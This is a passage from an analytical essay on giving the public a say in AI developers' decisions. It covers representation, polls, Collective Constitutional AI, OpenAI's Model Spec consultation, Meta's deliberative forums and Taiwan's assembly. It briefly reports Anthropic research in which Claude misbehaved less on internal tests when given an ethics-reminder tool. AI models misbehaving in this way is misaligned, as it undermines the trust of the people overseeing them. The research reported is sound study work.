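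Goodin therefore preferred to count everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. But someone also has to choose which outcomes are on the agenda, and the agenda could include almost anything. He concluded that the principle, fully applied, would give "virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". He knew this was impossible, and suggested as a second-best solution that international law might compensate people for harm from decisions on which they had no vote.

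The risk of an engineered pandemic illustrates this difficulty because it affects the whole world. Compensation would be useless to the dead. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss several other suggestions, including weighting each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. This can work well for local harms. Suppose a data centre would cost each of 5,000 neighbours $300 a year and save each of a million distant customers $2. The neighbours bear $1.5 million of a total effect of $3.5 million, so they would hold about 43% of the votes despite being 0.5% of the people. But if a pandemic threatens everyone about equally, every vote has about the same weight, and the result is again a world referendum. Giving somewhat more weight to people in poorer countries with worse health care would be fairer but no easier to organise.

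Goodin later proposed a more practical limit in *Democratically Binding* (2011), arguing that an ideal democracy could let anyone vote but should still restrict what they may vote on. A developer could similarly consult very widely on a narrow question, such as how large a chance of mass casualties any product could justify, without asking about the engineering.

People can also have influence without voting. Fung and Gray mention rights to speak, and duties on decision-makers to review how their choices affect others. They describe a modest use of the principle as a tripwire. If a decision seriously harms people who have no means of influencing it, someone should look into it. This version seems the most useful for AI developers because it exposes omissions, such as a risk report that weighs harm to people abroad without asking any of them, though it gives no formula for dividing power.

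### Who can speak for whom

Most affected people will never attend a meeting, so someone has to represent them. Drawing on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, Wielinga and Buijsman ask whether a representative is accepted by the people they represent, resembles them, and advances their interests. Elected officials tend to do better on acceptance, and people chosen by lot tend to do better on resemblance. A proxy, who speaks for a group that did not choose them, may advance the group's interests without being accepted by its members or resembling them.

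The four reasons for a say apply unevenly to three groups with obvious claims.

| Reason for a say | Families of people harmed after using a chatbot | People living near data centres | Everyone exposed to catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Knowledge | Strong | Strong on local effects | Weak |
| Legitimacy | Weak | Strong on where to build | Strong |
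| Trust | Strong | Strong | Weak outside the company's markets |

Families of people harmed after using a chatbot, some of whom have sued developers, have the strongest claim to a say based on what they know. A parent may have read the conversations, noticed the child's behaviour change and tried to report the problem. Their claim based on lack of consent is less clear, because the user may have accepted the terms of service, though a child's acceptance means little and the parents may have accepted nothing. The families would be a poor substitute for the public as a whole. A rule that ended every conversation at the first mention of despair might have saved their relative, but it might also cut off adults who find such conversations helpful.

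A random sample would rarely include these families. If such a harm has affected one household in 10,000, a panel of 100 people chosen by lot has about a 1% chance of including one of them, and a panel of 1,000 has about a 10% chance. A company that wants to learn from these families must invite them directly or go through an advocacy group. Advocacy groups can pass on lessons from many cases and spare families from repeatedly telling a painful story, but they also have their own campaigns. A company can reasonably ask which families a group has consulted and whether any disagree with it.

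People living near data centres are easier to identify. *AI backlash is brewing* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, describes communities that face higher utility bills and strain on their water supply, and that often say they are consulted but don't feel heard. Choi Won-jin of the Korean news agency Newspim reports that 72% of respondents in Quinnipiac's September poll opposed a new data centre in their area, up from 65% in March.

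These neighbours already have elected local officials, who can refuse a building permit or attach conditions to it. Those officials may put tax revenue over quiet for residents, so people on the affected streets may also need their own representative. Their claim to a say covers where and how the company builds, but it gives them no more right than anyone else to judge whether a model is too dangerous to release.

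Catastrophic misuse could affect so many people that nobody fully represents them. Legislators answer only to their own voters, and an American senator has little reason to weigh deaths in Bangladesh as heavily as deaths in Ohio. A national random sample also leaves out people in other countries, which is one attraction of proposals for a global citizens' assembly. Expert reviewers such as METR can judge the evidence on other people's behalf, but they can't know from their training how much risk those people would accept.

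Treating everyone as affected can also hide the people whom AI is hurting now. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that talk of existential risk was pushing aside present dangers such as the military use of AI. A developer could survey a representative sample of the public about extinction without hearing from anyone who lives beside one of its data centres.

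Participation can also leave participants worse off. Wielinga and Buijsman warn that companies may use the testimony of marginalised people to make a product run more smoothly without advancing those people's own aims. They recommend paying participants, letting them choose which issues to raise, and recording their views so that others can check what happened to those views.

### Expertise and secret evidence

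The most common objection is that lay people don't understand the technology. This is plainly true of the technical part of a safety decision, such as estimating how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen.

Defenders of public judgment sometimes appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. When each voter is right 55% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84% of the time, and in a group of 1,001 it is almost always right. But if each voter is right only 45% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 16% of the time, and larger groups do even worse. A bigger panel is therefore less reliable on a technical question where most people share the same misconception.

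Steingrüber and Baum add that experts could use the theorem too, by voting among themselves. The theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, but the case for public participation in value judgments rests partly on doubt about whether such judgments have one. The better reply to the expertise objection is to divide the work. Specialists estimate the risk and explain how uncertain they are, and the public's representatives judge whether the benefits justify it. The division will never be perfectly clean, because specialists make value judgments when they choose which harms to measure. One reason to give participants a right to set the agenda is that it lets them question those choices.

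Secrecy is a stronger objection, since some test results are too dangerous to publish and a developer has fair reasons to protect some commercial information. De Troya and colleagues report a proposal for public algorithms that would also suit AI developers. Sensitive details would go to intermediaries, such as oversight authorities and watchdogs, who can understand them and act for the people affected. A panel judging acceptable risk mostly needs to know the size of the danger, the strength of the safeguards and the main points of dispute, and an intermediary could confirm these without revealing how to cause the harm.

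This moves the problem to the choice of intermediary. Conrad Stosz, who used to run the US government's AI testing centre, told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking for more oversight from it. The AP story, published in the Los Angeles Times, said they were instead planning to set their own auditing terms and pick their own evaluators. An intermediary chosen that way gives the public little reassurance. Some secrecy also has nothing to do with public safety. IHRB reports that technology companies successfully lobbied for provisions in EU law that keep the energy and water use of individual data centres secret from people living nearby. A sensible rule would require companies to say whom each secret protects.

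### Speed, competition and the polls

A public panel does not need to meet before every model release, because most of the important judgments do not need remaking each time. A panel could consider the thresholds, the list of harms that count and the acceptable level of risk before any particular model is ready, and staff could then apply the results. Waiting for a new panel each time would cause long delays, since developers release models every few months and a well-run panel can take as long. Even if participation slowed releases, developers could still withdraw a dangerous model without a panel's permission.

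The objection about competition is harder to answer. If one developer accepts a month's delay and a less careful rival does not, the rival may take the lead and the world may be less safe. An essay from Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, describes a broader form of this argument, that only large technology companies have the knowledge, money and speed to beat undemocratic countries in an AI race. The essay rejects this as a reason to leave the decisions to those companies.

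The argument has force against long delays but hardly any against notice, written replies or access to evidence, which take a company little time. It also depends on how dangerous the rivals are. The company has an obvious interest in overstating that danger, and outsiders with access to the evidence could check its judgment. The experts in the Delphi study ranked competition itself among the five most severe risks, with a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years.

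In American polls, large majorities favour safety over speed. The main recent polls are the AP-NORC poll in Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*; the Reuters/Ipsos poll in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*; the Fox News poll in Balara (2025), *Voters say go slow on AI development*; and Quinnipiac's.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
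|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 24–28, 2026; 2,140 adults (Labow) | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast, at about the right pace or too slowly | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, September 24–27, 2026; 1,202 adults | Whether companies should have to "meet independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, same survey | What US companies should do about the pace of development | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% speed up |
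| Reuters/Ipsos, to September 20, 2026; 1,277 adults | Whether safe and responsible development or staying ahead of the world matters more | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
| Fox News, December 2025; registered voters (Balara) | A careful approach, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |

The 27% comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The two smallest figures on pace come from the Egyptian news site El Balad, which also reported that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important to keep competing with China. Most of the public apparently wants both safety and competition, and puts safety first when it has to choose.

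Five differently worded questions all point the same way, so the general direction is hard to dispute. The exact percentages deserve less weight because they depend heavily on question format, as two Ipsos polls show. In the Reuters survey, 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one, with the rest unsure or not answering. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, leaving almost nobody undecided.

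None of the questions in the table specify how long a delay would last or what people would go without in the meantime. Someone who supports safety standards "even if it slows down AI development" may imagine a few weeks without a better chatbot, or several years without a cancer drug. The polls show that Americans would accept some delay for the sake of safety, but not how much, and they include no one outside the United States.

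### Whether a company should run its own democracy

Some critics argue that because the public should decide, a company should not organise the process. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, makes five objections to involving more people more deeply in decisions about AI. He argues that legitimacy does not require it, that it duplicates existing government, that the time and money it takes create new injustices, that it is morally short-sighted, and that it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that inspire it. He would rather make the administrative and executive bodies that already make collective decisions more democratic.

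Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, reaches a similar view by examining Anthropic's constitution for Claude. He praises the document's seriousness but writes, "Transparency, however, is not the same as democratic authorization." He also worries that a thorough corporate document makes questions look settled when the public should still be arguing about them.

Abiri's best example is the US Department of Defense's demand in February 2026 to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Its contract set those limits, because Claude's constitution doesn't cover the company's military models. Abiri gives Anthropic credit for resisting but argues that legislatures, treaties and democratic publics should decide whether AI may pick bombing targets. A public panel at Anthropic would not have been an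 adequate substitute, because an American company would probably not have included the people living near the targets, who had the most to lose.

Wielinga and Buijsman reply to Himmelreich that legislation always leaves important choices open. For example, a law might require AI-generated text to carry a watermark, but that would not mean voters had approved replacing translators. Companies still make the choices that the law leaves open, and the people affected have a reason to want a part in them. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions.

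The current state of public institutions also weakens Himmelreich's case for relying on them. Austin recounts that President Trump threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory power if they tried to slow development, then hosted their leaders to sign a voluntary agreement to regulate themselves. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well. But the public still sees a role for government, since 80% of Verasight's respondents wanted federal authority to block a risky system. Voters can also remove elected officials, but not the members of a corporate panel.

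Fung and Gray ask what a democrat should say about the duties of kings in a world where kings will rule for a long time. Surely kings should listen, explain themselves and accept some limits, but doing so doesn't make them elected. The same holds for developers. Rights to be notified, to receive a reasoned reply or to obtain a short delay are worth having while the law requires little of developers, but a company would be wrong to present a panel's approval as the public's consent, or to cite its panel as a reason for legislators not to act.

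## Consultation: surveys and online input on how models should behave

OpenAI and Anthropic have both consulted the public since 2023, mostly about how their models should behave and mostly through online exercises with about a thousand people each. Neither company had to act on the answers, so these exercises give a fair idea of how much a developer will change voluntarily.

### Ranking risks with OpenAI listening

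The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an early exercise that ran for two weeks in June 2023. The nonprofit recruited 1,000 Americans who matched the population on age, gender, income and region. A website showed them pairs of possible endings to a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public", and they chose the ending they preferred from each pair. They could also add their own. OpenAI joined as a "committed audience", which meant it would meet some of the participants, consider the results and respond to them.

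The nonprofit wrote 92 of the 136 endings and participants wrote the other 44, including all of the top five. That would happen about three times in a thousand if authorship made no difference. Endings that arrived late may have had fewer votes, and scores based on fewer votes are more likely to be extreme. Even so, people seem to have recognised their concerns better in each other's words than in the organisers'.

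The organisers had hoped to learn which risks most needed new tests. They sorted the endings into 15 categories, and the three most popular (oversight, understanding and governance) all concerned how people handle risk in general. The categories about particular dangers all ranked lower, with misuse the highest among them. The most popular ending said that people should fully understand what AI systems are and how they work, because relying on something they don't understand is a huge concern. The least popular ending called for scrapping regulations and letting the technology run wild.

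The moderators removed statements that they could not act on, such as one participant's view that humankind should not be dabbling in AI. The ranking could therefore show how people wanted AI to be built, but not how many wanted developers to stop building it.

Six participants then joined a roundtable with OpenAI. One daily ChatGPT user compared it to satellite navigation, which had already changed how people remember places, and worried about losing the ability to think critically. The Collective Intelligence Project used the findings to recommend that companies monitor the effects of models after release, create tests for overreliance, show that they enforce their rules on acceptable use, share data on how people use the models, explain the technology in plain language, and set up forums that connect public input to decisions.

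In a two-paragraph reply in the report, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and mentioned its existing work on AI literacy, its network of outside testers and a grant programme. It did not commit to a new test, a release of usage data or a date. OpenAI kept its promise to respond, but people with a right to a reasoned reply could have expected an answer to each recommendation.

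### Ten grants for democratic inputs

OpenAI's grant programme paid external teams to build and test ways of collecting public input. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied. A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts in democratic governance chose ten, and each received $100,000.

Several of the teams' findings cast doubt on treating a single survey as the public's view. Many teams found that opinions changed often, even from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were also more supportive of how models behaved in general. Most teams had serious difficulty reaching people with poor access to digital technology. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, had trouble transcribing its discussions because the available speech-recognition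 software performed poorly on Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon.

One team, Collective Dialogues, looked for rules that rival political groups could all support. Every guideline it produced with American participants, including those on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But every session included a few people who thought it wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions, whatever the reason, and a majority vote overruled them.

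The grants did not directly change any model. OpenAI published the teams' code and announced a new "Collective Alignment" team of researchers and engineers to build a system for collecting public input and encoding it in its models. In February 2025 OpenAI described pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and said it wanted to consider much broader public input in future versions of its Model Spec.

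### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic went further in 2023 and trained a model on rules from the public. Its training method, Constitutional AI, uses a written list of principles. A grader model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes that kind of answer more likely. Anthropic's employees had written the list used for Claude. *Collective Constitutional AI* describes an attempt to replace it, for an experimental model, with a list based on input from about a thousand Americans.

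The company worked with the nonprofit that had run the risk-ranking exercise. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 adults submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote to agree, disagree or pass on short statements and can add their own. The researchers started with 21 statements because participants in a pilot without examples had been confused about what to write. Each person had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one.

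The sample matched the adult population on age, gender, income and geography, but participants had to say they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Huang and colleagues thought this would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, but their test was much stricter than having heard of it. The filter kept out nonsensical input, but it also excluded many people who will live with the effects of AI without taking much interest in it.

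Moderators then cut the 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates, abuse, gibberish and anything irrelevant or technically infeasible. Anthropic acknowledged that some of these decisions were debatable. One rejected statement was that people with a criminal record should not have access to AI and that its makers should limit illegal uses. A list of principles for a model's answers can't settle who may use the model, because that is a decision about deployment.

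### How Polis scores agreement

The researchers had to choose among the 275 statements. Counting total votes would have let a large group outvote a small one, so they used a score that Polis provides for this purpose. The software sorts participants who vote alike into opinion groups, estimates the chance that a random member of each group would agree with a statement, and multiplies the estimates.

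The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, gives its formula for estimating each group's agreement with a statement in *Group Informed Consensus*. The formula adds 1 to the number of people in the group who agree and 2 to the number who voted, then divides the first total by the second. These additions give a statement with no votes an estimate of 50% and prevent a single early vote from producing an estimate of 0% or 100%.

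Suppose Polis finds one group of 98 voters and another of 48, and everyone votes on two statements.

| Statement | Group A (98 voters) | Group B (48 voters) | Total who agree | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately popular everywhere | 74 agree: 75/100 = 0.75 | 37 agree: 38/50 = 0.76 | 111 of 146 (76%) | 0.75 × 0.76 = 0.57 |
| Loved by A, disliked by B | 97 agree: 98/100 = 0.98 | 19 agree: 20/50 = 0.40 | 116 of 146 (79%) | 0.98 × 0.40 = 0.39 |

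The divisive statement has more supporters, but the moderately popular one has a much higher score. Neither would have entered the public constitution, because the cut-off was 0.723. With two groups, a statement equally popular in both needed about 85% support in each to reach it (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72).

The researchers set that cut-off by taking the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They wanted a list of similar length that their training method could handle. The cut-off was based on length, not on a theory of how much agreement a principle needs, so a longer company constitution could have allowed more public principles.

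*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as a promising route to more democratic alignment but objects that it is still a kind of majority rule. The objection is partly right. The score protects a minority that votes together, because Polis will usually give it its own group. It does little for people scattered through the larger groups, since a statement can pass comfortably with 10% of each group against it.

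The score also depends on how Polis draws the groups, as its makers warn. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) criticises the score for relying on a single division of the participants. A statement might win support from both of the groups that Polis found and still divide older and younger participants. Huang and colleagues could not detect such a split because, for privacy reasons, they chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group.

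Blair and colleagues also point out that the Polis score can behave oddly when groups differ in size. Suppose 60 of 100 participants support a statement, and the participants are divided into groups of 70 and 30. If support is 60% in both groups, the score is 0.36 (leaving out the smoothing). If all 30 members of the small group agree but only 30 of the 70 in the large one do, the score rises to 0.43, although most of the large group does not support the statement. Remesh, a rival platform, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, so it would score the even split higher, at 0.60 against 0.43. Blair and colleagues would instead average over many divisions, using each of the other statements to split the participants into those who approve of it and those who don't. In their tests, this was much less sensitive to missing votes than the Polis method.

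### What the public constitution changed

Polis sorted Anthropic's participants into two opinion groups, but the groups agreed on most things. The median statement scored 0.70. The groups split over two opposing statements that failed, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. The resulting constitution therefore covers what most people share and leaves out this long-standing political dispute. It also gives no guidance for cases where two of its principles conflict, which Huang and colleagues list as a limitation.

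About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do rather than what it should avoid.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public's and the other Anthropic's. The models scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3% for the public's model and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). People who chatted with both found them similarly helpful but slightly preferred Anthropic's on harmlessness, by a margin that was only just statistically significant.

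The public's model did better on a test of social bias, which checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the relevant facts. Its bias was lower on all nine dimensions tested, with an especially large drop for disability. Anthropic called the difference "clear but small". The researchers compared only one model of each kind, so some of the difference could be chance variation in training. They also used the same training prompts for both models, so some of the public's principles may have had few relevant examples. Anthropic thought reusing the prompts was probably a mistake.

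The two models also answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other declined to answer. The public's model was more likely to decline to give political opinions. Both behaviours fit a constitution that emphasises objectivity.

These were custom-trained test models, the same size as Claude Instant, one of the smaller models Anthropic sold at the time, and the company had not promised to use the public's list in its products. In March 2024 Anthropic said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights, taken from this research, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. This is the only principle from the exercise, which involved about a thousand people and nearly 40,000 votes, that Anthropic is known to have put into a product. Participants had no power to require the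 company to adopt any of their principles.

### OpenAI's 2025 study of its Model Spec

In its largest published exercise, OpenAI showed people a model's answers and then inferred rules from their preferences, whereas Anthropic had asked people to write rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that around 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

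OpenAI selected prompts for which reasonable people might disagree about the best answer. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their rankings. They also scored ready-made criteria for a good answer and wrote their own.

To compare these preferences with the Spec, OpenAI built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model that used the Spec to rank the same four answers. Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time on average. If OpenAI measured agreement on each pair of answers, random choices would have matched the ranker about 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

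The figure probably overstates how far the public endorses the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker had already learned from human preference data, so its agreement with people may partly reflect that data rather than the Spec. The Spec is also vague enough that a different model might apply it differently. And people can prefer the answer a rule recommends without accepting the rule.

OpenAI then used two methods to find changes to the Spec that would close the gaps. In the first, a reasoning model examined the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with participants. In the second, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, such as that participants would want a model to pick up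 on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but no researcher could read the answers of a million people.

The proposals then went through OpenAI's internal review, where staff weighed them against safety policy, product plans and risks that the data could not show. OpenAI says a change is less likely to be adopted if it applies to a higher level of the Spec's order of authority. The top levels contain the rules that users and developers cannot override, including those against contributing to catastrophic harm. Public input was therefore most likely to affect the defaults, which users can often change themselves.

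OpenAI adopted some changes, including, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), revised guidelines on generating political content. It rejected two other proposals. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) says these would have allowed political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI attributed both refusals to practical challenges at that stage. Its reviewers had considered whether looser rules could enable mass manipulation, and it noted that participants had judged erotica without having to think about children's safety or emotional dependence.

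These reasons are fairly good. Someone choosing between two answers on a screen sees one conversation, while a company has to consider what happens when millions of people get the same answer. But participants had no chance to respond to that argument. OpenAI also admits that it did not show them its final proposals, so nobody confirmed that the changes it adopted were the ones people wanted.

Still, this study had a clearer effect than the others. OpenAI revised a document that governs its products, said which ideas it had rejected, and published the responses so that others could check its interpretation. Participants got much of what they would be entitled to if they had a right to a reasoned reply, although the company could have withheld all of it.

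### What happened after the study

OpenAI has since reused the same data in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which turned the participants' criteria into checklists for judging answers, with about 15,000 criteria across 986 prompts. One version keeps nearly all the criteria, including contradictory ones. A shorter version keeps up to four popular and compatible criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues concede that it often reflects the dominant views in the group.

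To check the method, the researchers recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries, who ranked fresh answers to 140 of the prompts. The checklists matched the participants' combined ranking on about three quarters of the comparisons, but matched an individual's choice a little over 60% of the time, which shows how much individual preferences differ from the average. Several of OpenAI's models met about two of the four criteria in the shorter checklists. The researchers warn against assuming a higher score is always better, since the public's preferences may conflict with principles such as safety or intellectual freedom.

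This follow-up tested a way of measuring preferences and did not ask participants about new changes to the Spec. In October 2025, Sam Altman revived one of the refused ideas outside the consultation, announcing that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December. The company then missed that date.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes collective alignment as one of several sources of public feedback, alongside feedback forms and published criticism. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and staff from across the company approve the final text. People outside the company can comment, but they have no vote and no guarantee that the result will be explained to them.

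### Anthropic's conversations with religious and philosophical groups

Anthropic's 2026 consultation involved far fewer people and much longer conversations. Its report, *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, describes meetings with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company wanted to learn how these groups think good character forms, and hoped the answers "might inform" Claude's constitution, its training and the behaviours Anthropic tests. It also planned to use the meetings to explain its own views about where AI is heading.

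In one conversation, scholars of neuroscience and character formation kept returning to the role of a mentor, someone to turn to when under pressure to act against one's own values. This led Anthropic's researchers to test whether a model could use something similar. They gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often called it just before taking a consequential action, and misbehaved markedly less on several internal tests when the tool was part of its decision process. Anthropic does not yet know how much of the improvement comes from the reminder and how much from pausing to call the tool.

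A survey probably would not have produced that idea, which came from experts thinking aloud with people who could try it out. These conversations are better at generating ideas than at showing what the public wants. Anthropic chose whom to invite, and a theologian who can explain how a tradition understands virtue does not necessarily speak for its followers. Anthropic plans to talk next with legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions, and to move on to how AI is changing work and the distribution of power.

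### Risk thresholds and release decisions

None of these exercises, as their organisers describe them, asked participants to set a risk threshold or judge whether a company should release a model. The 2023 ranking came closest because it was about safety and participants ranked oversight first, but OpenAI's reply did not mention any change to how the company sets risk thresholds or decides on releases. OpenAI keeps the Model Spec separate from its Preparedness Framework, and the public input has gone into the Spec.

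Huang and colleagues wrote that their method did not cover governance decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting from public input on those decisions or by seeming suitable for them without changes.

Model behaviour is easier to consult people about. Anyone can read two answers and prefer one, and the company can write the result into a document and reverse a bad choice in its next update. Public input doesn't always favour caution. A few months before its 2025 study, OpenAI moved persuasion from its Preparedness Framework to the Model Spec. Participants' preferences in the study pointed to a looser rule on tailored political content than the company would accept.

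Questions about catastrophic risk would be harder to write, but they need not involve secret evidence. A developer could ask people whether it should release or hold back a hypothetical model that would save 500 lives a year through better medicine but carry a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone kill a million people. The expected deaths from misuse are 100 a year (1,000,000 ÷ 10,000), so someone who counts only expected lives would release the model. Many people might refuse because they give extra weight to a disaster on that scale. By varying the numbers, the developer could find roughly where most people change their minds and compare that with the risk its own framework allows.

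Survey answers about very small risks would be less reliable than a vote on whether a chatbot should be polite. Few people have a settled view about a 1 in 10,000 risk, and a small change in wording could change the results substantially. Respondents would also need to know how uncertain the risk estimates are, and would probably want to hear from people who disagreed with them before deciding.

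## Deliberation: panels and citizens' assemblies on AI

In a deliberative process, participants receive information, hear opposing cases and discuss a question together before they judge it. Organisers usually choose participants by lot, a practice called sortition, so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and region. Governments have held citizens' assemblies of this kind on abortion law, climate change and online privacy. Meta has adapted the method for questions about its products. Two advocates of assemblies now want a global one to help decide how fast AI develops.

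### How a deliberative poll works

Meta's October 2023 forum on generative AI used Deliberative Polling, a method developed by James Fishkin, who leads Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla et al., 2024) describes each stage.

YouGov, a polling firm, interviewed 16,344 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 of them expressed interest in joining online discussions. The organisers invited 3,974 of these to deliberate and put the other 1,502 in a control group, which was asked to complete two surveys without deliberating. In the end, 1,545 people deliberated and 1,108 controls completed both surveys.

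Participants received briefing material, vetted by an advisory committee, with arguments for and against 38 proposals. They then met by video in small groups. Stanford's software moderated by managing the queue to speak, prompting people who had not volunteered, stepping in when someone was uncivil and moving the group through the agenda. Near the end of each discussion, it helped the group write questions, which experts with competing views answered in a session for all participants. After a weekend of deliberation, each participant filled in the questionnaire again, so groups did not have to agree.

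The control group shows how much opinion would have changed without the event. Suppose support for a rule rises from 40% to 55% among participants and from 40% to 45% among controls. The event accounts for 10 of the 15 points, and the other five probably come from the news or from answering the same questions twice.

This evidence is weaker than a drug trial's. Only 39% of the people invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the controls finished, and people who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be unusually interested in them. Weighting the results by age, gender and education does not correct for that. Among the American participants, 59.5% had already used ChatGPT or something similar. In the survey that Anthropic's researchers cited for their 2023 exercise, about the same share had heard of ChatGPT at all.

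Unlike a survey, a deliberative poll estimates what people would think after hearing the arguments. Its results differ most from a survey's where people start with no opinion. Germans were asked whether chatbots meant for information should favour predictable answers over edgy ones, and the share who did not know fell from 14.1% before the weekend to 2.7% after it. Agreement rose from 63.2% to 75.0% and disagreement barely moved, so the new supporters seem to have come mainly from the undecided.

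### What the companies' forums found and changed

Some of the largest changes in opinion at the 2023 forum concerned privacy. Among Americans, opposition to chatbots using people's past conversations without telling them rose from 35.7% to 51.8%. Among Spaniards, support for using those conversations when users know about it and can delete them rose from 74.6% to 87.8%. Some safeguards became less popular after discussion. The share of Spaniards who wanted a chatbot to remind users with every reply that it is a bot fell from 21.6% to about 6%, as people moved towards periodic reminders or a single notice at registration. These are raw changes among participants, not adjusted for changes in the control group.

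The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact also rose by four to nine points in each country, and the share who had used a chatbot rose by seven to 12 points. A company that makes chatbots has reason to welcome these changes. But the share of American participants who agreed that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose too, from 57.3% to 69.0%, so the briefing did more than promote the technology.

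Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* covers the October 2024 event, where participants from five countries discussed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for their users. Participants supported agents that remember conversations, adapt to regional culture and respond to emotional cues, especially if users can control these features. Meta then joined Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft in a forum on agents. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants were comfortable with agents doing repetitive or low-risk tasks, cautious about complex medical and financial tasks, and more open to agents acting autonomously if the user gave final approval.

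Meta lists all its forums in an overview that it updated in March 2026.

| Forum | Countries | Participants | Product change that Meta's overview names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate misinformation, 2022 | Brazil, France, India, Nigeria, US | 257 | None |
| Bullying in the Metaverse, 2022 | 32 countries | More than 6,300 | "Mute assist", a speech-detection tool for public virtual worlds |
| Generative AI, 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 | None |
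| Generative AI, 2024 | India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa | 887 | None |
| AI agents, 2025 (six companies) | India, US | 503 | None |

The only change it names came from virtual reality, not from any of the three forums on AI. After the 2023 forum, Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) said only that the company's teams had been reviewing the findings because they could help plan future work. The Behavioural Insights Team, which helped run the forums, judged that such processes produce "concrete and actionable recommendations", which makes the short list of actions harder to explain.

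Meta explains that its forums address long-term questions, so the public's input can influence several decisions over time. That may be true, but outsiders cannot check it unless Meta names the decisions. With the 2024 results, Meta promised to disclose more about how it uses the findings, and Stanford's lab promised calls with participants from each forum since 2022 to tell them what Meta had done. These promises give participants something close to a reply, but only afterwards and on Meta's terms. The forums are at about L1 on the Democracy Levels scale because Meta can drop their recommendations.

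### An assembly that a government answered

In 2024, Taiwan's government held an assembly on AI-generated scam advertisements that led to a law. The advertisements impersonated Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, and were costing citizens millions of dollars. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, had text messages sent to 200,000 random phone numbers asking what the country should do. Thousands volunteered to take part, and a lottery chose 447 of them to match the population.

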